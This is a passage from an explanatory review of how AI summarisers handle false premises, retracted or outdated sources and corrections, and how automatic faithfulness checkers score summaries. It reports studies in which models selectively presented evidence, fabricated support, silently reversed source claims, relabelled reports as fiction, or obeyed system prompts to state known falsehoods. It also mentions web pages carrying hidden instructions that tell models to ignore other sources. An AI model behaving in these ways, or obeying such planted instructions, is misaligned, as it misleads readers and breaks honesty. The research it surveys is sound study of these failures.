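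The researchers also took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive, including some about a claim that other researchers had disproved more than a decade earlier. Neither experiment asked for a summary, but a model should be more likely to mention a retraction when asked to judge an article's quality than when asked to summarise it.

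Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), did include summaries. They tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted articles, ten of them among the most cited retracted papers and five retracted shortly before the study. One was Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article on bowel disease and autism in children. For each article, they asked the tools to:

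1. give an overview of publications on its topic;
2. list relevant articles on the topic;
3. summarise the article, given its title and authors;
4. say whether it was retracted;
5. explain why it was retracted.

The researchers required answers to state the retraction explicitly, so "heavily criticised" counted as wrong. The table shows how many of the 15 articles each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included without a warning in its answers to the first two questions.

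| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three tools are designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them rely on fixed databases that aren't regularly updated with retractions. The low scores don't show how often the tools failed on the summaries alone, because one wrong answer to any question made the whole set count as a failure. The tools also had to find or recall each article, so the task differs from summarising a document that the user supplies. The tests took place between June and September 2025, and the paid versions might have done better.

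The fifth question presupposes that the journal retracted the article. The premise was true here, but a tool could have used it as a hint. Labenbacher and colleagues later added a comparison group of sound articles, but they asked only the first two questions about those articles. The study therefore can't show whether a tool would invent a reason for a retraction that never happened.

Another experiment did test for false alarms. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which ones had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They wrongly marked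 almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. The difference suggests that the chatbots relied partly on Boldt's reputation. When the researchers repeated the test three months later, some chatbots labelled papers "worth double-checking".

A source can also become outdated without being retracted. In 2018, an article could correctly report that US regulators had not approved an Ebola vaccine. A summary that repeated this in the present tense today would be false, because the regulators approved one in 2019. No journal would retract the article for that, so a tool that checked only for retraction notices would miss the problem. If the summary gave the source's date, readers could at least see that the claim might be outdated.

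### False premises in requests

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, studied how models respond when a user assumes something false. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five requests that expressed increasing confidence in the claim. For the false claim that Tensol works in older people, the five requests might look like this.

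| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Does Tensol lower blood pressure in older people? |
| Mild | I think Tensol lowers blood pressure in older people. Is that right? |
| Unequivocal | What evidence shows that Tensol lowers blood pressure in older people? |
| Writing request | Write a report on how Tensol lowers blood pressure in older people. |
| Writing demand | I need a report proving that Tensol lowers blood pressure in older people, with citations. |

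The researchers compared models with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. A language model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or staying neutral. A response was correct if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or stayed neutral on a "mixed" one. The table gives the percentage of correct responses across all five levels. "Without" means minimal reasoning for GPT-5 Mini, and "with" means medium reasoning for GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS.

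| Model | False claims, without reasoning | False claims, with reasoning | Mixed claims, without reasoning | Mixed claims, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1 | 58.1 | 25.7 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7 | 67.2 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3 | 68.3 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 | 73.2 | 18.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 73.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

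Every model challenged more false claims when it used reasoning, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of them. They failed more often as the user sounded more confident, with failure rates reaching 37% to 70% for writing demands. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the reasoning models had supported a false claim. In 57% of these, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 43%, the reasoning showed the model choosing to select favourable evidence, omit contrary evidence or misrepresent facts. About 12% of the responses contained fabricated evidence, nearly always in response to a writing request or demand.

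The results for writing tasks are harder to interpret than those for questions. Someone who asks for a report in support of a claim may want the best case for it, and a model that writes one is following instructions. The request "Summarise why Marlin stopped the trial" is closer to the unequivocal questions, because the user wants information and has the facts wrong. A summariser also has a document that may contradict the premise, while the models in this study had to rely on what they already knew. The document helps only if the model checks the premise against it before writing.

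*When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models did not reliably resist illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw, so ignorance can't explain all of these failures. Training on human ratings can encourage models to tell the truth selectively, and may also teach them to agree with the user.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, have included a false-premise test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the card from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures are not comparable with those in earlier cards. On a separate test of whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false, Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%.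 The tests used different questions, but the gap suggests that these models are more likely to accept a falsehood assumed in a request than to state one when directly pressed to.

Newer models aren't always better in this respect. In the later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it more often obeyed system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) to make claims it knew to be false.

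### Premises that are true only in some cases

The request "Summarise how Tensol lowers blood pressure" is based on the premise that Tensol lowers blood pressure, which is true for people under 60 but false for older people. A partly true premise is harder to spot than a plain falsehood because a search for evidence will find some. The Tensol article reports a fall of 4 mmHg compared with placebo, and a model that stops reading there will seem to have confirmed the premise. To find the problem, the model has to look for a group in which the claim fails, although nothing in the request suggests one exists.

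A partly true premise is also harder to correct. If a user asks why Marlin stopped the trial, a model can point out that Marlin didn't. But replying that Tensol does not lower blood pressure would replace one error with another. The model has to accept the premise for one group and reject it for the other.

The mixed claims in Sathyanathan and colleagues' study are the closest available test. Models gave the required neutral response to only 4% to 26% of these claims, and reasoning lowered the scores of four of the six models. It made the models more decisive, which helps when a claim is simply true or false but hurts when the right answer is "it depends".

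The test has two weaknesses as a measure of how models treat narrow premises. "Mixed" can cover several kinds of claim, including ones with a correct half and an incorrect half. A model could also score well just by being vague. GPT-OSS without reasoning had the best result on mixed claims and the worst on false ones, which suggests that it often failed to take a position. A better test would check whether the response named the condition under which the claim is true.

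### AI summaries above search results

In an ordinary web search, a question with a false premise may lead to pages that repeat it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of this. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

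In mid-July 2026, the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines, three of which regularly produced AI summaries. NPR applied three tests to each AI answer:

1. Did it begin with an accurate answer or a direct challenge to the premise?
2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or its sources at any point?
3. Did it reach the correct conclusion?

An answer counted as a debunking only if it passed all three. It was a complete failure if it passed none, and "muddled" otherwise.

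The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and the AI summaries did so less often but still in most cases. NPR also counted how often each kind of tool failed to challenge the falsehood at all. Ordinary search results counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. Search results failed more often than chatbots but less often than AI summaries.

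Google's AI Overviews usually debunked the false stories in the test, Bing's summaries usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. These rates cover different sets of questions, because Google produced a summary for all but three questions and Bing for fewer than half. Bing's rate is based on fewer than 15 summaries. Because every story was false, a tool that rejected all premises, including true ones, would have scored perfectly.

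Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and links. But readers can miss context that comes late in an answer. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers in France, Meta AI attributed a false story that thousands had stayed there illegally to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot added in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, but someone who read only the opening would believe the story.

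NPR found that the AI summaries rarely included late warnings like this one. The summaries' limited space may be part of the reason. Chatbots sometimes examined where a claim came from. ChatGPT, for instance, noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. A short summary would have to leave something else out to include such a remark.

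A model's accuracy also depends on the available sources. Claude cited outlets aligned with the states in question more often in its unsuccessful answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. His work with other researchers also suggests that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. If so, the newest falsehoods would be the hardest to catch, because fact-checkers have had the least time to write about them.

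### A task that asks only for compression

Besides trust in sources and agreement with users, the task itself may lead a model to repeat false premises. A summary gives the main points of a text in fewer words, and a model can do this fully without considering whether those points are true. A warning about a false premise takes up space, and a checker that compares the summary with the source may count the warning as unsupported.

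This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. It also can't be complete, because the models tested by Omar and colleagues accepted about a third of the falsehoods even when the prompt specifically asked for errors. A direct test would give a model the same flawed document twice, asking once for a summary and once for a list of any errors. If the model listed an error that it had repeated in its summary without comment, the task would be the cause. If it missed the error both times, the cause would more likely be ignorance or too much trust in the text.

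Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better answer when he follows up by asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and then summarise them. Unlike a request for a shorter version, this instruction makes checking part of the task.

### Comparing sources with one another

A program can look for errors in a summary of several documents by comparing the documents. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes a method that also rewards accurate sources. In its example, a user asks what to do in Paris today. Three pages report a severe weather alert, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions for language models to ignore everything else. An ordinary summariser might recommend the park.

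Their method has four steps:

1. For each source, a model drafts a summary of all the other sources and splits it into claims. Leaving a source out prevents it from influencing the claims used to judge it.
2. A model records whether each source supports, contradicts or does not address each claim.
3. The program scores each source by comparing its positions with those of the others.
4. It discards sources with low scores, and a model writes the final summary from the rest.

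The score has to distinguish informed agreement from agreement that would occur anyway. For source i, another source j and claim k, it is

S(rᵢₖ, rⱼₖ) − S(rᵢₗ, rⱼₘ)

where rᵢₖ is source i's position on claim k. S is 1 if two positions match and 0 if they differ or if either source does not address the claim. The first term compares the two sources on the same claim. The second compares i's position on one claim, l, with j's position on a different claim, m, where agreement can only be a coincidence. The program averages the result over all claims and all other sources.

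Suppose 60% of the claims are true, and source j supports exactly those and contradicts the rest. The table shows the expected scores of three possible sources.

| Source i | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports only the true claims | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Supports every claim | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Supports only the false claims | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.48 |

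A page that endorses every claim agrees with j on 60% of them but gets no credit for it. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a source maximises its expected score by checking its facts and reporting them honestly. The reward is inclusion in the summary, where users will see the source. In their experiments, the method also produced more accurate summaries than taking the majority view of the sources or relying on a language model's own judgment.

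The proof assumes that the other sources are informative on average, and that any two sources agree only because both reflect the truth. Propaganda networks violate the second assumption by publishing the same story on many sites. If the copies outnumbered independent reports, they could support one another and push the accurate pages below the threshold. Scientific articles that rely on a retracted finding could support it in the same way. Several outdated pages could also outweigh one with new information.

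Narrowly true claims would also be difficult to detect. If five news stories reported that Tensol lowers blood pressure and none mentioned age, comparing them would not reveal the omission. If a model had only one document to summarise, it could detect the mistake about headaches only from its own knowledge or by searching elsewhere.

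## Whether a summary should correct its source

Sentence D of the Tensol summary repeats the article's mistake that high blood pressure causes headaches. A model could instead leave the mistake out, replace it with the truth or flag it. Flagging means telling the reader that a claim is false, disputed, limited or only attributed to someone. The argument for flagging has three premises:

1. Readers treat the statements in a summary as information about the world.
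2. When a summary repeats a falsehood without attributing it to anyone, some readers come to believe it.
3. The model can often recognise the falsehood.

If all three are true, a model that repeats the falsehood misleads readers when it could have avoided it. The conclusion that it should flag the falsehood also depends on the assumption that warnings do more good than harm.

### What readers believe

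Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested something close to the first premise. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms and some with none. The summaries moved people's attitudes towards the position the summary took by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They had less effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, and only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed either.

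The first premise holds for many requests, but not all. A search summary answers a question about a topic, whereas someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract says. Many readers want to know both what a source says and what is true of its topic. A patient who asks for a summary of the Tensol article probably wants to know what it says and whether the tablet would help. Sentence D doesn't mention the article, so the patient has no reason to read it as only a report of what the article says.

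People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. This illusory truth effect supports the second premise. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after correction for small studies' tendency to report large effects. Some studies found the effect even in people who knew the relevant facts.

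The effect of repetition is small, varies widely between studies and is unreliable for extremely implausible statements. These experiments also compare repeated statements with new ones, while a reader may see a claim only once. But in Sim, Eiger and Kohno's experiment with AI summaries of a video, people who had read a single misleading summary were much less likely to remember the right road sign than people who had read an accurate one.

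### What the model recognises

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims. When the claims stood alone, the models corrected 80% to 99% of them. The researchers then put the same claims into routine work requests that described a task, specified the output and discouraged unrequested comments. The models no longer corrected between 19% and 90% of the claims they had corrected before. GPT-5.1's correction rate fell from 96.3% to 10.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 99.0% to 68.3%.

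This is close to a direct test of whether the task itself discourages correction, although the falsehoods were in requests, not documents. The rates may exaggerate how often a single request would fail, because the researchers tried up to ten versions per claim. The median number of attempts needed to get an uncorrected answer ranged from one to four, depending on the model.

Chen and colleagues also examined the internals of Qwen3.5-9B. Its internal representation of a false claim was almost identical in the two conditions, but in the early layers, attention to the claim was about 40% lower when the claim was part of a task. Adding a "correction" direction to the residual stream raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. Apparently, the model contained the knowledge needed to correct the claims but did not use it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a similar result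 from a small test of 25 facts, in which a model corrected falsehoods when asked to but accepted them when the prompt assumed they were true.

The main objection to the third premise is that a model may also "correct" things that are true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared methods for handling false presuppositions on four collections of questions. In almost all settings, methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on ordinary ones. The researchers also classified 100 real chatbot questions and found false presuppositions in about 13%. At that rate, answering the question directly gave the best overall score. Asking the model to identify false presuppositions before answering gave the worst score on all four collections.

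Weak fact-checking was the cause. The table shows the percentage of presuppositions that Gemini 3 Flash judged correctly in two of the question collections, one about cancer and one generated from a database of facts.

| Evidence supplied | Cancer, false | Cancer, true | Database, false | Database, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 32.8 | 92.3 | 74.0 |
| Four passages | 95.0 | 26.7 | 95.0 | 67.7 |
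| All passages | 98.0 | 25.0 | 95.0 | 66.0 |
| Web search | 96.0 | 31.0 | 93.7 | 76.3 |

Gemini rejected nearly all the false presuppositions, but also many true ones. Suppose 1,000 questions each contained one presupposition, and 130 of the presuppositions were false. If Gemini were as accurate as it was on the database presuppositions with web search, it would reject 122 false presuppositions and 206 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its corrections would be wrong. If it were as accurate as it was on the cancer presuppositions, more than four fifths would be wrong. MiniCheck, the checker that Wan and colleagues used to study position effects, accepted only 40% to 46% of the true database presuppositions.

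These results are evidence against careless correction more than against correction in general. Wang and colleagues found that the checks often rejected presuppositions they could not verify. A more cautious model would flag a claim only if it had evidence that the claim was false. The overall score also weights needless corrections and missed falsehoods equally, though in medicine or law a missed falsehood may be much worse. But if fewer than 13% of the claims in a typical source are false, an even larger share of the corrections made by a summariser with the same accuracy would be false alarms.

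### Side effects of warnings

Even a correct warning can have unwanted effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research in which labels on misinformation made people trust unlabelled content more, because they assumed it had passed a fact-check. This is known as the implied truth effect. Flagging one claim in a summary might therefore make the other errors in it more believable. Other warnings have made people more suspicious of authentic information.

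Warnings do reduce belief in the claims they label, though. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared labels from AI, fact-checkers, other users and the platform. All lowered trust in false information, and AI labels had the largest effect by a modest margin. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which the label "false" eliminated the illusory truth effect, while a label saying that fact-checkers disputed the claim had little impact. A model that is confident and has good evidence should therefore say plainly that a claim is false. To limit the implied truth effect, it could add that it has not checked the other claims.

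### Reporting, correcting and adding a note

Some evaluators want a summary to report its source without correcting it. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents the PDSQI-9, a set of rating scales for AI summaries of patients' medical notes, which seven physicians used to complete 779 evaluations. The instructions tell raters not to count a clinically implausible statement as fabrication or falsification if the model is repeating it from a doctor's note. For the top accuracy score, every assertion must be traceable to the notes, so a summary that added a warning based on the model's own knowledge would probably get a lower score.

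This rule makes sense for the instrument's intended reader, a doctor about to see the patient. The doctor can recognise many errors and may need to know about a colleague's mistake because it could have affected the treatment. A patient reading the same summary would be less able to recognise the errors. The instrument still requires models to resolve some conflicts within the notes. If an early note lists COVID as suspected and a later one rules it out, a summary that gives COVID as the diagnosis is wrong.

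*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* concludes from reviewers' comments that a summary should not carry forward "wrong information" from its source. In the study, each of the ten specialists wrote a short review answering one clinical question, and three models answered the same questions from abstracts of published research. The specialists then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. Based on the comments, the paper also warns against including doses that researchers had tested but regulators had not approved. Such a dose could mislead a doctor even if the summary reported it accurately.

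The study's correctness score did not measure whether reviews caught errors in their sources. Reviewers deducted points for invented content, misinterpreted literature and fabricated citations, so a review that accurately repeated a source's error would lose no points. The specialists scored 9.14 out of 10 and Anthropic's Sonnet 9.12, but these scores don't show whether Sonnet was as good as the specialists at catching such errors. The comments also leave open whether a writer should omit an error or correct it. A silent correction makes the source look more accurate than it is, and if the correction is wrong, the reader can't tell.

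Zahraei and colleagues accept a third approach, in which the summary reports the claim and adds a clearly separate disclaimer. They count this as faithful, along with a summary that only reports the claim. They don't accept a correction that runs on from the summary with "however", or a loaded word such as "debunked" that the source doesn't use.

Researchers tested 22 model versions on 940 pairs of invented study reports. The reports in each pair differed only in their central claim. One report's claim agreed with what models generally accept, and the other's conflicted with it. Every model summarized the conflicting reports less faithfully. When models were asked directly for a one-sentence summary, the gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One version of Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9% of its summaries of reports with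 conflicting claims on health, science or social groups. Models therefore already correct their sources quite often, but frequently in ways that readers can't see.

Telling a model just to report the source can make its reports less faithful. Gemma 3 12B often added separate disclaimers to reports on sensitive subjects, and these were the only form of disagreement that counted as faithful. When the researchers told it not to add its own knowledge, opinion or judgment, which ruled out such disclaimers, its faithfulness on these reports fell by 26.3 points.

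Attributing a claim to its source can also cause problems. Zahraei and colleagues' instructions treat "according to the document" as hedging if no disclaimer follows, because it weakens a claim that the source presents as established. But Rashkin and colleagues use almost the same phrase to define faithfulness. The PDSQI-9 discourages words such as "claims" and "reportedly" because they can suggest that a patient is not believable. "Says" is more neutral. An attribution can also be false. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that models sometimes attributed an invented premise to a passage when only the user's question contained it.

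For a general reader, it is usually best to attribute the claim to the source and put the model's correction in a separate note. This takes more space than silently correcting the claim, but it lets the reader see both the original claim and the correction, which is especially useful when the correction is wrong.

### How a checker scores a correct warning

A correct warning usually contains information that the source lacks, so a faithfulness test can penalise it. The table shows four ways of handling the headache claim and the result of a strict sentence-by-sentence check for each.

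| Approach | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat it | Patients will notice when Tensol works, since high blood pressure causes headaches. | Pass |
| Leave it out | None | Nothing to fail |
| Correct it silently | Patients may not notice when Tensol works, since high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. | Fail |
| Attribute it and add a note | The article says that patients will notice when Tensol works because high blood pressure causes headaches. Note: The best evidence indicates that high blood pressure does not cause headaches. | First sentence passes, note fails |

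Under the strict evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias*, both sentences of a summary consisting of A and D would pass. If the writer replaced D with the attributed version and its note, the note would fail and the other two sentences would pass. Under the strict rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful, so the summary would fail because of the note, which is its only true statement about headaches.

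Other judges apply similar standards. The judge in *LEMON* treats true information that the source does not support as baseless content, and it flagged a correct explanation of DNA replication because the passage did not include it. It also flagged an introductory phrase noting that the passage gave no specific details, but the paper counts that flag as a mistake.

The judge instructions in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) go further, defining one type of error as misinformation that is present in the original text and another as information that is not. This may just be a loose version of the usual distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors. But a judge following them literally would penalise a model both for repeating the headache claim and for warning about it, so the model could avoid a penalty only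 by leaving the claim out. Developers who trained a model to score well on such checks could teach it to omit warnings.

A fairer test would check the attributed sentence against the source and any separate disclaimer against outside evidence. Zahraei and colleagues' method does only the first. Their judge accepts a disclaimer without having to check that it is correct, so a model could attach one to every true report and still get a perfect faithfulness score.

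### Hard cases

Witness testimony is the clearest case for reporting a claim without correcting it. If a witness says that a car passed a yield sign and a photograph shows a stop sign, the mistake is evidence about the witness's reliability, and a silent correction would hide it. The summary can attribute the claim with "the witness said", and any note about the photograph should be separate. A model summarising someone's beliefs for research may need to leave out even a separate note. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told a model to summarise each participant's conspiracy belief, without judging it, in one sentence that the participant would agree with. They planned to measure how strongly the participant believed that sentence, so a warning would have interfered with the measurement.

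Fiction and satire contain false statements that readers aren't meant to believe. A summary of a Sherlock Holmes story only needs to call it a story, without noting that Holmes never lived in Baker Street. Similarly, a summary of a joke news report only needs to call it satirical. A claim about real medicine in a novel could still deserve a note if the reader might act on it.

A model can also apply such a label wrongly. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, it recast 57.5% of the reports with conflicting claims on sensitive subjects as satire, fiction or hypothetical. The researchers had invented the reports, so suspicion was reasonable, but nothing in them was presented as a joke or a story.

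When an article debunks a rumour, a summary can correct the rumour by reporting what the article says. Suppose an article says many people blame headaches on high blood pressure, then explains why they are wrong. A summary that mentions only the belief is unfaithful to the article, but one that says the belief is false will pass even a strict check. The summary should put the correction first, since some readers will stop after the opening sentence.

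Sources newer than the model's knowledge are the hardest case for correction. A model trained only on pre-2019 text would have learned that US regulators had not approved an Ebola vaccine. Given an article about the 2019 approval, it might "correct" a true statement. A silent correction would introduce an error that simply reporting the article's claim would avoid. A separate note disputing the claim would also be wrong, but the reader could still see what the article said and check its date. Web search may not solve the problem, since it raised Gemini's acceptance of true database presuppositions only from 74.0% to 76.3%. If the model can't find evidence either way, it should say that it could not confirm the claim, not that the claim is false. Such a mild warning may have little effect on readers, which would be an advantage here because the article is right.

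## How automatic checkers test a claim against the source

A checker takes a source and all or part of a summary, and returns a verdict or a score. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) surveys more than 40 studies of this kind of evaluation and sorts the automatic methods into four groups, based on entailment, question answering, graphs and large language models. Early checkers relied mostly on entailment or questions. Developers now mostly use large language models as judges, or smaller models trained on examples that large models wrote. The newer checkers still use some of the older steps, which have the same weaknesses as before.

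The Tensol summary can test each method. Sentence A is correct. B places the eleven dizzy people in the placebo group instead of the Tensol group, C omits the age limit, D repeats the article's mistake about headaches, and E adds a true fact about strokes.

### Entailment models

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers had trained these models mostly on pairs of single sentences, and early attempts to use them on whole articles failed. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which such models reached 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. In the paper's own example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence.

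Their solution was to compare one pair of sentences at a time:

1. Split the source into M sentences and the summary into N.
2. Run every pair through the entailment model. This fills a grid in which Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest number in its column.
4. Average these N numbers.

Score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

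In the example, the highest numbers were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence stood out and the score was 0.67. The grid below applies the same method to the Tensol summary, with invented but plausible probabilities.

| Source sentence | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlin Pharma tested the tablet Tensol on 240 adults for 12 weeks. | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
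| In people under 60, blood pressure fell 4 mmHg more on Tensol than on placebo. | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| In older people, it fell no more on Tensol than on placebo. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eleven people on Tensol and 4 on placebo reported dizziness. | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Because high blood pressure causes headaches, patients will notice when the tablet works. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
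| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.10** | **0.85** | **0.97** | **0.05** |

The score is 0.59. B and E correctly get low numbers, and D gets a high one because the article makes the same claim. C shows a weakness of the method. The article's third sentence is evidence against C, at least for older people, but the method discards it because it keeps only the best match in the column.

Comparing a claim with one source sentence at a time also fails when the evidence is spread over several sentences. For example, the claim "In older people, blood pressure fell no more on Tensol than on placebo" is correct, but the only source sentence about older people refers to blood pressure as "it". A model given only that sentence can't link "it" to blood pressure, so the claim could get a low score.

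A single wrong probability can also decide a column's maximum. Laban and colleagues built a second version that sorts all the numbers in a column into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of labelled summaries, 5 points better than earlier methods. That was a good result for 2021, when much weaker models wrote the summaries, but the entailment program in Williams's 2026 study failed on summaries from newer models.

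### Questions and answers

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, started from the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. Their checker, QAGS, worked in three steps:

1. Pick names and noun phrases from the summary and have a model write questions that they answer. Filter out poor questions and keep 20.
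2. Have a second model answer each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary.
3. Measure how many words the two answers share, and average the results.

Score = (1/K) Σₖ F1(aₖ, bₖ)

K is the number of questions, aₖ is the answer from the source and bₖ is the answer from the summary. F1 is 1 if the two answers consist of the same words and 0 if they share none.

One summary of a rugby report stated that Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. When a question-answering model was asked who had scored his first try of the season, the model's answer was "Kevin Sinfield" based on the summary and "Joel Moon" based on the report. The mismatch lowered the score and, unlike a probability alone, showed which words were wrong.

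On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS scores correlated with human judgments at 0.55, compared with 0.30 for the best method that counted shared words. On the more heavily reworded BBC summaries, the QAGS correlation was only 0.17. Wang and colleagues suggest that QAGS did well on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries because they often fused two sentences incorrectly, which changes the answers.

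Three questions about sentence B show how the method can catch this kind of error and how it can miss it.

| Phrase from B | Question | Answer from summary | Answer from article | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven | How many people on placebo reported dizziness? | Eleven | 4 | 0 |
| Placebo | What were the eleven people with dizziness taking? | Placebo | Tensol | 0 |
| Dizziness | What did eleven people on placebo report? | Dizziness | Dizziness | 1 |

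The third question has a false premise, since only four people on placebo reported anything. A model that fails to detect this will answer "dizziness" from both texts, and the question will count in the summary's favour. Scoring answers by shared words can also give credit for a wrong number. If the article had said "4 people" and the summary "eleven people", the answers would share one of two words and score 0.5.

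Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, improved the method by testing alternatives for each component. They tried using a model trained on 40,000 human judgments to compare answers, instead of counting shared words, and they scored a question 0 if the source did not answer it. They also discarded questions that even the summary could not answer, since these were usually badly written. Their best version did 14% better on average than earlier question-based checkers and also beat SummaC. Combining questions with entailment did better still, because entailment covers whole sentences and questions cover details.

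Sentence C would pass because both texts give 4 mmHg as the amount by which Tensol lowers blood pressure, and no phrase in the summary would prompt a question about age. QuestEval, another checker from 2021, also writes questions from the source and looks for the answers in the summary. The question "In which age group did Tensol do better than placebo?" would have no answer in the Tensol summary, which would expose the missing condition. Fabbri and colleagues object that using such questions confuses faithfulness with relevance, since every summary leaves most questions about its source unanswered. But a checker for half-truths has to consider omissions, as TRACER does for political claims.

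### Splitting a summary into claims

*FActScore* (2023) gave long texts, such as biographies, a score based on atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A model splits the text into these facts, and a program then retrieves passages from a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and decides whether they support each fact. The score is the supported share:

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σₐ I[C supports a]

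Here y is the text, A is the set of its atomic facts, a is one of these facts and C is the knowledge source. I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Sentence A contains three facts (Marlin tested Tensol, on 240 adults, for 12 weeks), D contains two, and B, C and E contain one each. If a checker compared these eight facts with the article and accepted sentence C, it would mark six as supported, for a score of 0.75.

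The knowledge source determines what the score measures. If C is the article, the score measures faithfulness, so D passes and E fails. If C is a medical encyclopedia, E passes and D's claim about headaches fails. But A also fails, because no encyclopedia mentions the Tensol trial.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open version of the program, states three assumptions behind the score: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that information in the source does not conflict or overlap. All three often fail for summaries. For example, evaluators disagree about C, a side effect matters more to patients than the length of a trial, and a patient's notes may give one diagnosis early on and another later.

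Splitting can hide a wrong group as well as an invented cause. A model could turn sentence B into two facts:

- Eleven people reported dizziness.
- People on placebo reported dizziness.

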